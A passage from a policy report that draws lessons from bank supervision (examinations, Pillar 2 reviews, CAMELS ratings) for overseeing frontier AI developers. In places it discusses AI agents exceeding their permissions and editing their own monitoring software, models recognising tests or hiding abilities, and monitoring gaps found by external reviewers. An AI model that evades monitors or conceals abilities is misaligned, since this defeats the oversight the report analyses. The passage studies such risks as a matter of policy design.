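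A regional explanation, such as the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana, is unlikely. The pattern also appears when thrifts in Arkansas are compared with those in neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered equally little, and it remains when Texas is excluded. Commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, took no comparable extra risk.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) examines the effect of more supervision, whereas the thrift episode shows what happens when supervision nearly disappears. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose borders date from its founding, and each regional Reserve Bank pays special attention to the largest banks in its district. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the top five in one district, while a similar bank ranks much lower in another. The top-ranked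 banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had a 15 to 25 per cent smaller share of bad loans in their lending, and their earnings were steadier. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which is evidence against the common complaint that supervision stifles business. The matching can't fully rule out the effect of other advantages that a leading bank in a small district may have, such as loyal customers.

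The Bank of Italy's inspections of small mutual banks come close to a randomized trial. Each year officials list the eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm selects which ones to inspect without warning. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) found no significant differences beforehand between the selected banks and the other eligible banks. After an inspection, banks increased the loans they classified as bad by about 3.6 per cent and their provisions for losses by 3.8 per cent. Both changes came within a quarter, which suggests that the banks had been hiding losses.

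Lending by the inspected banks fell by about 2.3 per cent and took seven quarters to recover. The entire fall came from loans to failing firms, some of which the banks had kept alive to avoid admitting a loss. Healthier firms received more credit and hired more people. Examination evidently changed how the banks ran themselves, as well as what they reported. Passalacqua and colleagues also found that board members were more likely to leave after an inspection and that the banks hired more staff for their control departments.

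Even automated checks can change how banks behave. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied the Central Bank of Brazil's use of software to supervise banks. When the software led supervisors to scrutinise a bank, it raised its provisions by around 20 per cent and cut credit to its weaker borrowers by nearly 5 per cent, according to a summary from the Belgian Financial Forum. Hsu's plan to leave routine checks to software therefore looks plausible, at least where the data come in a standard form.

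In all of these studies, the officials who examined the banks, or their colleagues, could also demand corrections. The thrifts lost their supervisors along with many of their examinations, and Italian inspectors can impose sanctions. So we cannot infer from these results how a firm responds to an examiner who can only watch and report, as METR does at Anthropic.

They also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Large banks fail so seldom that Hirtle and colleagues had to use bad loans and unstable earnings as signs of danger, and they had to leave the very largest banks out of their comparison because no similar banks existed. The thrift study does count failures, but these were common at the time, with about a quarter of federally chartered thrifts outside the district failing between 1983 and 1990. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A future supervisor might learn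 that examined developers have fewer security lapses, but not how much this reduces the chance of the worst outcomes. There are also too few frontier developers for a strong statistical comparison.

### What banks tell examiners and nobody else

A bank shows its examiners information it would not publish, such as a list of the borrowers most likely to default, its own estimate of its losses, or an auditor's complaint about a senior manager. If this information became public, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, customers would lose their privacy, and rivals would learn the bank's plans. US law therefore treats examination reports, ratings and most findings as confidential supervisory information, which even the bank may not freely disclose. A bank can also share its lawyers' confidential advice with its supervisor and keep the right to withhold it from opponents in court.

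These protections encourage bankers to be frank, although supervisors could demand most of the material anyway. They also save examiners time, because bankers who trust their supervisor can point out a problem that would otherwise take weeks to find.

This arrangement leaves the public knowing very little. Depositors and investors usually hear of a serious problem only when it leads to a public order or a bank failure. Legislators can't easily tell whether an examiner missed a problem or found it and did nothing, and they learned what examiners had written about Silicon Valley Bank only after it collapsed. The arrangement also hinders independent research. Central bank staff wrote or helped write every one of the studies above, in most cases with data that outsiders cannot get.

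Examination does not require this much secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds security matters. Neither nuclear plants nor AI developers have depositors who might panic. An AI supervisor would still have to protect trade secrets, customers' data and details that could help an attacker. It could do much of this by redacting reports before publishing them, as METR and Anthropic already do.

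Wills's worry that a supervisor's files would attract hackers is well founded. In February 2025 the OCC disclosed a break-in to its email system through an administrator's account, and in April it told Congress that the breach was a major security incident. The intruders had read emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the OCC used in its examinations. Bloomberg reported that they had been in the system since mid-2023 and had accessed about 150,000 messages belonging to roughly 100 officials. It also reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had cut back on sending the agency information electronically. A bank that doubts its supervisor's security has good reason to share less, which makes the next examination worse.

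An AI supervisor could lose more sensitive information than a bank supervisor. Its files might describe an unfixed way around a model's safeguards, and anyone who stole a copy of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) would have the model itself. Bank examiners could move off-site because the information they needed could be sent safely enough, but examiners of AI developers should use the models on the developer's premises and equipment, and no copy should leave. This precaution would not have prevented the OCC breach, which exposed the agency's own correspondence, so an AI supervisor would also have to guard its notes and emails about as carefully as a developer guards its models.

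### What an AI examiner would need to see

An examiner would naturally start with the evaluation results, and would want all of them, including those from tests that the company abandoned or did not publish. They would also want a record of how hard the company's staff tried to draw out dangerous abilities, because a low score means little if the testers made little effort. Finally, they would ask whether the model showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, since it might behave differently in real use.

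A developer's logs of internal use are the closest equivalent to a bank's daily figures. They record what the developer's models do for its staff, including which systems AI agents enter, what permissions they have, which of their actions the company's monitoring software blocks, and how employees respond to its alerts. No team could read all of these logs, but software could pick out unusual cases, and examiners could read a sample of the rest to see what the software misses.

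For example, a developer's weekly report might show 40 attempts by AI agents to exceed their permissions, up from 10 the week before. The examiner asks an engineer, the head of security and the executive in charge of research what happened. The engineer blames a new coding tool, the head of security has not heard about the attempts, and the executive says the problem has been fixed. Because their answers don't match, the examiner opens a targeted examination, checks 200 alerts from the past month and finds that nobody looked at 30 of them. The examiner would conclude that the company does not review all its alerts, a problem that matters even if the 40 attempts were harmless and that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

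Safety staff are often the first to know about a problem, so examiners would need to speak to them without their managers present and compare what they say with what the board was told. Some evasion is unavoidable. Financial firms have to keep business conversations on company systems so that officials can read them later, but colleagues can still talk in person. AI developers could be held to the same rule, but it would miss those conversations too.

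Training decisions may matter most, because some of the worst risks arise before a model has any customers. The examiner would want to see the documents managers relied on when they decided to start a training run, change what it rewards, or continue after a warning sign, and the names of those who objected. Bank examiners read lending committee minutes for much the same reason. Asking how managers became comfortable with a decision would work as well at an AI developer as it does at a bank.

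Examiners would need to use the company's models, including unreleased ones, on its premises. They could do most of their other work remotely.

Evaluators embedded in AI developers have had some of the access that bank examiners have. METR's staff had employee-like access at Anthropic, but their October assessment covered the speed of research, not whether particular training runs should have gone ahead. In the same month, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. The assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as a slow bank examination, and a developer can change a great deal in that time, so a steady supply of internal reports is more important for an AI examiner than for a bank examiner.

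Oversight of frontier AI developers still lacks horizontal examination, in which an examiner compares the same practices across firms. An evaluator who works by invitation can compare only the developers that agree to take part, on terms each of them negotiates. A developer with unusually weak controls can decline to take part, and it has the most to lose from the comparison.

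## Supervisory review of a firm's own risk assessment

Bank examiners leave most of the work of finding risks to the bank, so they need a way to judge how well the bank does it. The Basel standards make this judgment a regular procedure. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital ratios for every bank. Under Pillar 2, each bank assesses its own risks and supervisors review the assessment. Supervisors can require capital above this minimum if a bank's risks or weaknesses call for it.

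The Basel Committee's *Four key principles* (2019) gives banks one duty under Pillar 2 and supervisors three:

1. A bank should work out how much capital its own risks require and plan how to maintain it.
2. Supervisors should review the bank's assessment and plan, and act if they are not satisfied.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to hold more than the minimum, and should have the power to require it.
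4. Supervisors should intervene early, before a bank's capital falls below what its risks require.

### The bank's assessment and the supervisor's challenge

A bank's own risk assessment is called the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). The bank lists every important risk it faces, estimates how much it could lose in severe but plausible conditions, and compares those losses with its capital. The directors decide how much risk the bank should accept, and an independent reviewer checks the process.

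A bank's assessment of its own risks should include those that Pillar 1 does not cover, such as losses on long-dated bonds if interest rates rise. The Basel Committee expects banks to consider even risks that nobody can measure well, such as damage to their reputation.

Supervisors then challenge the result by checking the data, the methods and the severity of the imagined conditions, because a small change in an assumption can greatly change the amount of capital a bank appears to need. They also check whether managers use the ICAAP's risk measures to set limits and judge each line of business. If managers rely on other figures to run the bank, they may have produced the ICAAP mainly to satisfy the supervisor.

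More capital is not always the right remedy. A bank with poor controls needs to fix them, and the Basel Committee lists other responses, such as closer monitoring and limits on dividends. Extra capital can still protect depositors while the bank makes these fixes, and supervisors can remove the requirement once the fixes work.

### The European Central Bank's yearly review

The European Central Bank (ECB) carries out its Pillar 2 work through a yearly review of each large euro-area bank, called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP).

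1. The supervisory team gathers the bank's regular reports, its ICAAP and a similar assessment of its liquidity, along with inspection findings and stress-test results.
2. It scores four elements: the business model, governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity.
3. It combines these into an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with pluses and minuses for scores of 2 and 3.
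4. It decides how much extra capital the bank must hold (the Pillar 2 requirement) and how much more it should hold (the Pillar 2 guidance, which is not binding).
5. It also decides what the bank must change about the way it works. The ECB calls these demands qualitative measures.
6. The ECB sends the bank a draft decision, considers its comments and issues the final version.

The average overall score in 2025 was 2.5, the best since 2016, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025). None of the 105 banks scored 1, and about a quarter scored 3 or worse. Governance scores improved but stayed worse than average, because some boards were ineffective and some banks could not report reliably on their own risks.

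The average Pillar 2 requirement was about 2.1 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The Lithuanian bank Artea bankas (2025) announced a requirement of 2.55 per cent for 2026, down 0.01 percentage points, and guidance of 1.75 per cent.

Supervisors can aim part of the requirement at a particular weakness. The ECB raised the requirements of six banks by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points because they had been slow to improve how they managed loans to heavily indebted companies. It also used qualitative measures to tell banks to change the membership of their boards, improve the stress tests in their ICAAPs, or prepare better for computer failures.

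The ECB has been simplifying the review. In 2025 it sent draft decisions by the end of July and final ones by the end of October. It also shortened the decisions and issued fewer qualitative measures so that supervisors could concentrate on the worst problems. A stable bank that needed no new requirements received only a short letter. For 2026 the ECB planned a new method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement, and in November the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements for 2027 would be broadly stable. A shorter list of measures is easier for a bank's board to act on, but supervisors may pay less attention to small faults that later grow.

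### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. Its Pillar 1 minimum is 8 per cent of those assets, of which 4.5 points must be common equity, meaning shareholders' money and retained profits. Certain kinds of debt that absorb losses can make up the rest. The ECB adds a Pillar 2 requirement of 2.2 per cent, of which 56.25 per cent, or 1.24 points, must also be common equity. All banks also need a conservation buffer of 2.5 per cent, all in common equity, to draw on in bad times.

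| Layer | Total capital | Common equity |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 8.0% | 4.50% |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.2% | 1.24% |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | 2.50% |
| Subtotal | 12.7% | 8.24% |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| Total with guidance | 13.7% | 9.24% |

The bank has €9.3 billion of common equity, or 9.3 per cent, so it meets the guidance with about €60 million to spare.

Suppose that the next year, supervisors find that the directors rarely question the managers' forecasts. They give the bank a worse governance score and raise its Pillar 2 requirement to 2.6 per cent. The bank then needs €400 million more total capital, including €225 million more common equity. Its common equity target, including guidance, rises to 9.46 per cent, which leaves it about €160 million short.

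The bank has not broken a binding requirement, but its supervisors will expect a plan to close the gap. If it had started with 8.4 per cent, the same change would have pushed it into its conservation buffer, and the law would have limited its dividends and bonuses. The ECB could also require the bank to appoint more independent directors, since the extra capital would not make the existing directors ask harder questions.

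### Stress tests and the qualitative objection

An ICAAP contains the bank's own view of its risks, so supervisors need a check that relies less on the bank's judgement. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe shock, such as a deep recession. The US Federal Reserve chooses the shock and calculates the losses with its own models, using data from the banks. In the European test, banks run a common scenario through their own models, and supervisors challenge the results. The American method is more independent of the banks, but a mistake in the Federal Reserve's models can affect every bank at once.

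The ECB uses the results to set its guidance. Average guidance fell from 1.3 to 1.1 per cent after the 2025 test, because the banks' high profits offset much of their projected losses. In 2026 the ECB also ran a reverse stress test, in which each bank started from a given loss of capital and identified geopolitical events that could cause it. Newsquawk's *ECB 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* reports that the exercise exposed weaknesses in how banks design their own tests. The exercise was not pass-or-fail, but supervisors can use the findings in the yearly review.

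For several years the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's capital plan even if the bank had enough capital. Each large bank submitted a yearly plan for dividends and share buybacks. Officials tested whether the bank could carry out the plan and still survive a severe recession. They also judged the models, data and controls behind the plan. If these were poor, the Fed could issue a "qualitative objection", which blocked any increase in dividends.

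In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans, only one of them because the bank had too little capital. It rejected the other four, from Citigroup and the US arms of HSBC, RBS and Santander, because of flaws in how the banks had planned. Citigroup had stayed above the required minimum in the stress test, but it could not adequately project revenue and losses in important parts of its global business and had not fixed some problems that supervisors had already raised. It had to keep its quarterly dividend at 1 cent a share instead of raising it to 5 cents as it had hoped.

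Banks complained that they could fail in public under standards the Federal Reserve had not fully explained. Objections became rarer, and the last one on qualitative grounds went to Deutsche Bank's US arm in 2018. In 2019 the Federal Reserve dropped the qualitative objection for most banks and began to phase it out for the rest. It said that large banks had greatly improved their planning and that ordinary supervision could deal with the remaining problems.

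The improvement suggests that the objection had worked, although the officials who reported the improvement had also judged the plans. Clearer standards would have answered part of the banks' complaint. Without the objection, supervisors still criticize a bank with weak planning, but the criticism is usually confidential and does not automatically affect dividends.

### Why banks' own models flatter them

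Large banks can use their own models to calculate the risk weights in Pillar 1, so a lower risk estimate reduces the capital they need. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers. Banks with less capital tended to report lower chances of default for the same borrower, so differences between customers could not explain the gap.

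Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig reached a similar conclusion about German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks that used their own models systematically understated the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain understated it more. Honest errors would make banks look riskier as often as safer, and would not be larger at banks with more to gain.

A model that understates risk can also mislead the bank itself. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that cut the reported risk of one trading unit by about half. The unit lost about $6 billion that year, and investigators later found errors in the spreadsheets behind the model.

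The Basel Committee has responded by requiring that a bank's risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard formula, regardless of the results from its own models. Banks still benefit somewhat from measuring risk carefully, but they gain less from understating it.

### Risk reports as self-assessments

AI developers have begun to write their own risk assessments. A developer's safety framework typically names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will apply when a model crosses it. Some developers also publish reports on how much risk their current models pose. Together these documents serve much of the same purpose as an ICAAP, but the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable and can revise the framework.

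Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the fullest example. Its 186 pages cover misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger. It acknowledges that it could be wrong if models are hiding more ability than its tests reveal, recognise tests more often than it believes, or gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model is even less independent than a bank's internal audit.

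Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, which it called Model 2, but it was not slowing development overall. A firm's self-assessment is more credible if the firm sometimes revises it to its own disadvantage. An outsider still needs to know whether the evidence supports a rating of "low" and whether that level of risk is acceptable.

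METR addressed the second question in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the risk report. The reviewers had none of the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

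METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that appeared only in the report's internal version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

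METR's agreement with the low risk rating depends on the models being weak, which will not last. More capable models can do more damage, so the rating will no longer be justified unless the safeguards or the evidence of alignment improve. Under the old US rules, supervisors could issue a qualitative objection to a bank that had enough capital but a poor plan. METR's review closely resembles such an objection, but Anthropic did not have to change anything in response.

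An earlier METR review followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report had said about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey. METR found that the company's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that favoured the company's conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with more precise questions, and other evidence that might give earlier warning.

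METR's access has varied with each agreement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other material, answered written questions and let reviewers interview staff. A year later, METR reviewed the misalignment assessment from the report alone. Bank supervisors decide for themselves when they need more than a document. When a company can block a review, the public is also left with a biased sample, since readers may never learn of the blocked reviews.

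A developer can also change the standard it assesses itself against. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. He also objected that a second framework, used alongside the first, does not bind Anthropic's internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Bank supervisors also want flexibility, which is useful when knowledge changes quickly, but under Pillar 2 the supervisor has the final say over how much safety is enough.

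### What could replace extra capital

Capital suits Pillar 2 because a supervisor can raise the requirement in small steps, and because capital absorbs losses and makes risk expensive for shareholders. An AI developer could set money aside or buy insurance to compensate victims, which would help after a limited accident. No reserve could compensate for a catastrophe, so an AI supervisor would mostly need measures that make one less likely. There is also no agreed measure of AI risk from which to calculate how much money or insurance a developer should have.

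**Extra safeguards** are the most direct way to address a specific weakness. Anthropic already uses some checks that flag a model's behaviour afterwards and others that block an action or confine the model to a sealed-off system. If a supervisor doubted the checks that flag behaviour afterwards, it could require more that block or confine, or require a person to approve an AI agent's riskiest actions. But the company usually tests its own safeguards and may overrate them. As with the Basel floor, a supervisor could require certain safeguards on every frontier model, however good the developer's own test results.

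A supervisor could also require a developer to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the evidence could not rule that out. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Under such a rule, developers with weak evidence might have to apply protections their models don't need, which would give them a reason to improve the evidence.

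**Limits on internal use** are the closest equivalent to the extra capital a bank holds while it fixes its problems. A supervisor could restrict which systems AI agents may enter, how many may run at once, or whether they may work on the software that monitors them. Examiners could check compliance in the logs, and the supervisor could relax the limits as the company fixed its problems. Unlike a ban on release, these limits would cover a model already in use inside the company, such as Model 2. They would also slow the company's research, which would give managers a reason to finish the fixes.

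**Slower scaling** means delaying or shrinking the next training run. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The following *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. These decisions show that a developer can slow down voluntarily, but OpenAI decided how far and for how long.

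A compulsory slowdown would be the least targeted of these measures. It could punish a company for a fault unrelated to training while its rivals moved ahead, and any cap on computing power would need frequent revision. A slowdown makes most sense when the assessment is so weak that nobody can tell whether a larger model would be safe.

After a finding like METR's, that the risk is probably low but the evidence is inadequate, a supervisor could start by restricting the developer's internal use of AI. It might give the developer 90 days to show that its monitoring catches planted violations, and until then bar AI agents from changing security software without a person's approval. If the developer missed the deadline, the supervisor could stop it from starting a larger training run until the monitoring passed.

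## Supervisory ratings and the management score

US supervisors sum up their work on each individual bank in a rating, using a system called CAMELS after the initials of its six components. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state supervisors agree on common standards, recommended the system in 1979 so that different agencies would judge banks on the same scale. It had five components until 1996, when the council added sensitivity to market risk and told examiners to pay more attention to how a bank manages its risks. Supervisors now rate more than 8,500 banks, savings institutions and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

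| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital | Whether the bank has enough capital for its own risks, which may take more than the legal minimum |
| Asset quality | How likely borrowers are to repay, and whether reserves cover the expected losses |
| Management | Whether directors and managers find and control the bank's risks |
| Earnings | Whether profits are large and steady enough to support the business and build up capital |
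| Liquidity | Whether the bank could meet withdrawals without selling assets at a heavy loss |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt earnings or capital |

Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. A rating of 2 or better is satisfactory. Failure is a distinct possibility at a composite of 4 and highly probable at 5.

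### Why the composite is not an average

Examiners choose the composite rating by judgement. An average would let strengths cancel out a weakness that could by itself destroy the bank. A bank with high profits and plenty of capital can still fail within days if it cannot meet withdrawals.

An average also gives every step on the scale equal weight. *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, a statistical study of how long banks survive, found that a downgrade raises the risk of failure more when the bank's rating was already weak, so a fall from 3 to 4 is more serious than a fall from 1 to 2.

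The definitions of the ratings set some limits on how much better a bank's composite rating can be than its worst component rating. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should have none worse than 4. In practice, the composite is rarely more than one step better than the worst component.

The 1996 version also told examiners to give management "special consideration", because a bank's safety depends on how well its managers respond when conditions change. The FFIEC (2026) proposed a revision in May and reported that management had been the most influential component between 2000 and 2025, especially in recent years.

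### What examiners look for in management

Examiners judge how well the directors oversee the bank, how managers prepare for new products, and whether internal controls, audits and risk reports are reliable. They also check whether the bank complies with the law, whether one person dominates the board, and whether insiders overpay themselves or do deals with the bank for their own benefit. Under the 1996 version of the rating system, they also consider whether the bank has capable successors for its leaders, how well it has responded to criticism from auditors and supervisors, whether it is willing to serve its community's banking needs, and its overall performance and risk profile.

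For example, examiners might find that a bank started lending to property developers before estimating the possible losses. If the borrowers are all paying on time, the examiners could give asset quality a 2 but management a 3.

### What a rating triggers

A bank rated 3 or worse pays more for deposit insurance and will find it hard to get approval for an acquisition. It can also expect closer supervision, possibly including an enforcement order. To count as "well managed" in law, a bank needs a 2 or better on both its composite and management ratings, as Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains. If it lacks that status, its parent company cannot freely expand into other financial businesses. A poor management score can therefore stop a bank's expansion even when its finances are excellent.

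Small banks with strong capital and high ratings can also go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. In September 2026 the agencies opened the longer cycle to more community banks, and up to 188 may qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

### The rating for large firms

The Federal Reserve has a separate rating system for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It has ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, but no composite rating. The possible grades for each are Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, and two failing grades, Deficient-1 and the more serious Deficient-2.

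Under the original rules, a firm with a single failing grade lost its "well managed" status, so poor governance alone could disqualify it. In the first half of 2024, about two-thirds of these firms had at least one unsatisfactory grade, although most met expectations for capital and liquidity. Bankers saw this as proof that the ratings no longer reflected financial strength.

The Federal Reserve relaxed the rule in November 2025. A firm with one Deficient-1 rating can now still count as well managed, but two Deficient-1 ratings or one Deficient-2 will disqualify it. The change took effect on 16 January 2026 and ended some automatic penalties, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025). The Federal Reserve still presumes it will take formal action against any firm with a Deficient-2.

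*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that roughly 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets were rated well managed by June 2026, up sharply from 2024. Some of those banks may have improved, but a more lenient definition of "well managed" would have raised the figure even if none had.

### The complaint about the management score

Bankers complain that the management score is too subjective. Unlike a capital ratio, which anyone can recalculate, it depends on judgment, and two examiners can read the same board minutes and disagree about the directors. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, many also see the score as a catch-all for vague criticisms and for faults that other scores already reflect. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller of the Currency, calls the second problem "double counting". For example, bad loans can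 lower the scores for both asset quality and management.

A bank that disagrees with its score can appeal, but usually to the agency that gave the rating, and it cannot argue its case in public because the rating is confidential. Julie Andersen Hill, the banking-law specialist who criticized embedded evaluators, found in a 2015 study that banks seldom appealed. A mistaken downgrade can also hurt a bank's customers, since research cited by the FFIEC found that lending grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks.

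The council's May proposal would address much of the complaint. It would end the special consideration for management. A management score of 3 or worse would generally require weaknesses that create "material financial risk", although unreliable reports, a failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law could also justify one. The management score would no longer cover succession planning, the bank's response to earlier criticism, its service to the community or its overall performance. A composite rating of 4 would require deficient financial performance, so weak management alone could not produce one.

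Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that bankers wanted stricter limits on downgrades and possibly no management score at all. But banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the council had not defined "material financial risk", *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports.

On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS, which keep the six components and focus the ratings on what materially affects a bank's finances and risks. The revisions are recommendations and take effect at an agency only if it adopts them. Gould said that the OCC would soon issue its own proposal and that its examiners would use the existing system until the agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

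Critics reply that a bank's management fails before its finances do. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. A bank with a weak risk committee can look healthy for years while interest rates are low. Examiners had recorded governance weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. The council accepted that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, and that some risks might then go unaddressed until they became serious. It expected the harm to be modest.

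The critics have the better argument about early warning, but the bankers are right that a score based on opinion needs limits. A management score is most useful when it differs from the other five scores, which is also when a bank can most plausibly dismiss it as one examiner's opinion. Dropping the test of how a bank responded to earlier criticism looks like a mistake from either side's point of view, because the test is one of the most objective parts of the score. Examiners can check the bank's response against a written list of what it promised to fix.

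### Whether ratings carry information

Examiners learn things that outsiders cannot see. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides on two recent papers, reports that ratings reflect both public data and examiners' private insight, and that they are more informative when examiners work on site and close to the bank. The FFIEC also cites research in which ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone.

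Part of this success is circular, because supervisors also decide when to close a bank. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors typically base closures on hard figures for a bank's remaining capital, but that they help produce those figures by making troubled banks recognize their losses. A rating of 5 shortly before a closure is therefore partly a forecast of what supervisors will do, which makes ratings look better at predicting failure than they would if someone else closed the banks.

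Ratings also go out of date quickly. Cole and Gunther (1995) compared them with a statistical model that used only banks' public accounts. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted better whether the bank would survive. A small bank on the 18-month cycle can therefore spend a year with a rating less accurate than a prediction based on its public accounts.

The rating also depends on who gives it. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set by law, so neither can choose to visit when a bank is doing badly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of the downgrades at their next turn.

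The rules and the banks were the same, so the difference must have come from the supervisors. The tougher supervisors were probably more accurate, since more banks failed in states where the state supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

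### An invented rating for an AI developer

No supervisor rates AI developers, but a rating modelled on CAMELS might look like this for an imaginary company.

| Component | What examiners would judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether the company's tests would reveal a model's dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Misuse safeguards | How well the company stops customers from using its models to cause harm | 2 |
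| Control of AI agents | Whether staff notice and stop agents that exceed their permissions | 2 |
| Security | How hard it would be to steal the model weights | 2 |
| Incident response | How quickly the company finds, contains and reports failures | 2 |
| Management | Whether directors and managers understand the risks and act on warnings | 4 |

The examiners found that the tests and safeguards were sound. But the chief executive had twice overruled the safety staff without telling the board, and managers had not fixed four of the six faults the supervisor had reported a year earlier.

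The six scores add up to 14, so the average is about 2.3, which rounds to 2, or satisfactory. If the composite can be no better than the management score, it becomes 4. Other rules give results in between.

| Rule for the composite | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.3, rounded to 2 |
| Average with management counted twice | 2.6, rounded to 3 |
| No more than one step better than the worst component | 3 |
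| No better than the management score | 4 |

Suppose a developer rated 3 needs permission to start a larger training run, and one rated 4 may not start it at all. The same findings could then allow a developer to proceed, require it to ask first, or bar it from starting, depending on the rule for converting findings into a rating.

The case for the cap is stronger for an AI developer than for a bank. Examiners would depend on the company for much of the evidence behind the other five scores, and its managers can weaken or switch off most of the safeguards. If the chief executive hides objections from the board, the supervisor has less reason to trust the five scores of 2.

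But the cap lets one contested score limit the whole rating, and it does not account for serious faults elsewhere. A developer with a 1 for management, a 5 for security and 2 for everything else also averages 2.3. The management cap would not change that average, even though the company's models would be easy to steal. A rule that the composite can be at most one step better than the worst component would produce a 4.

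The one-step limit is therefore the better rule for the composite. The law could attach separate consequences to the management score, as it already does for banks, which need a 2 or better on both the composite and management to count as well managed. The imaginary company would get a composite of 3 and could not expand its training until its management improved. Two teams could score management independently and explain any difference in writing. The company could appeal to officials who had not taken part in the examination.

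The 2026 revision of CAMELS would be a poor guide for AI supervisors. Bank examiners can often estimate how much money a bank's weak controls might cost it, but nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe well. An AI supervisor that had to prove a material risk of catastrophe before lowering a management score could therefore almost never lower one.

An AI developer's rating would probably also become outdated faster than a bank's. A supervisor would do better to update it whenever the developer trains a much more capable model or gives its agents wider permissions, rather than once a year.

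### Public scorecards

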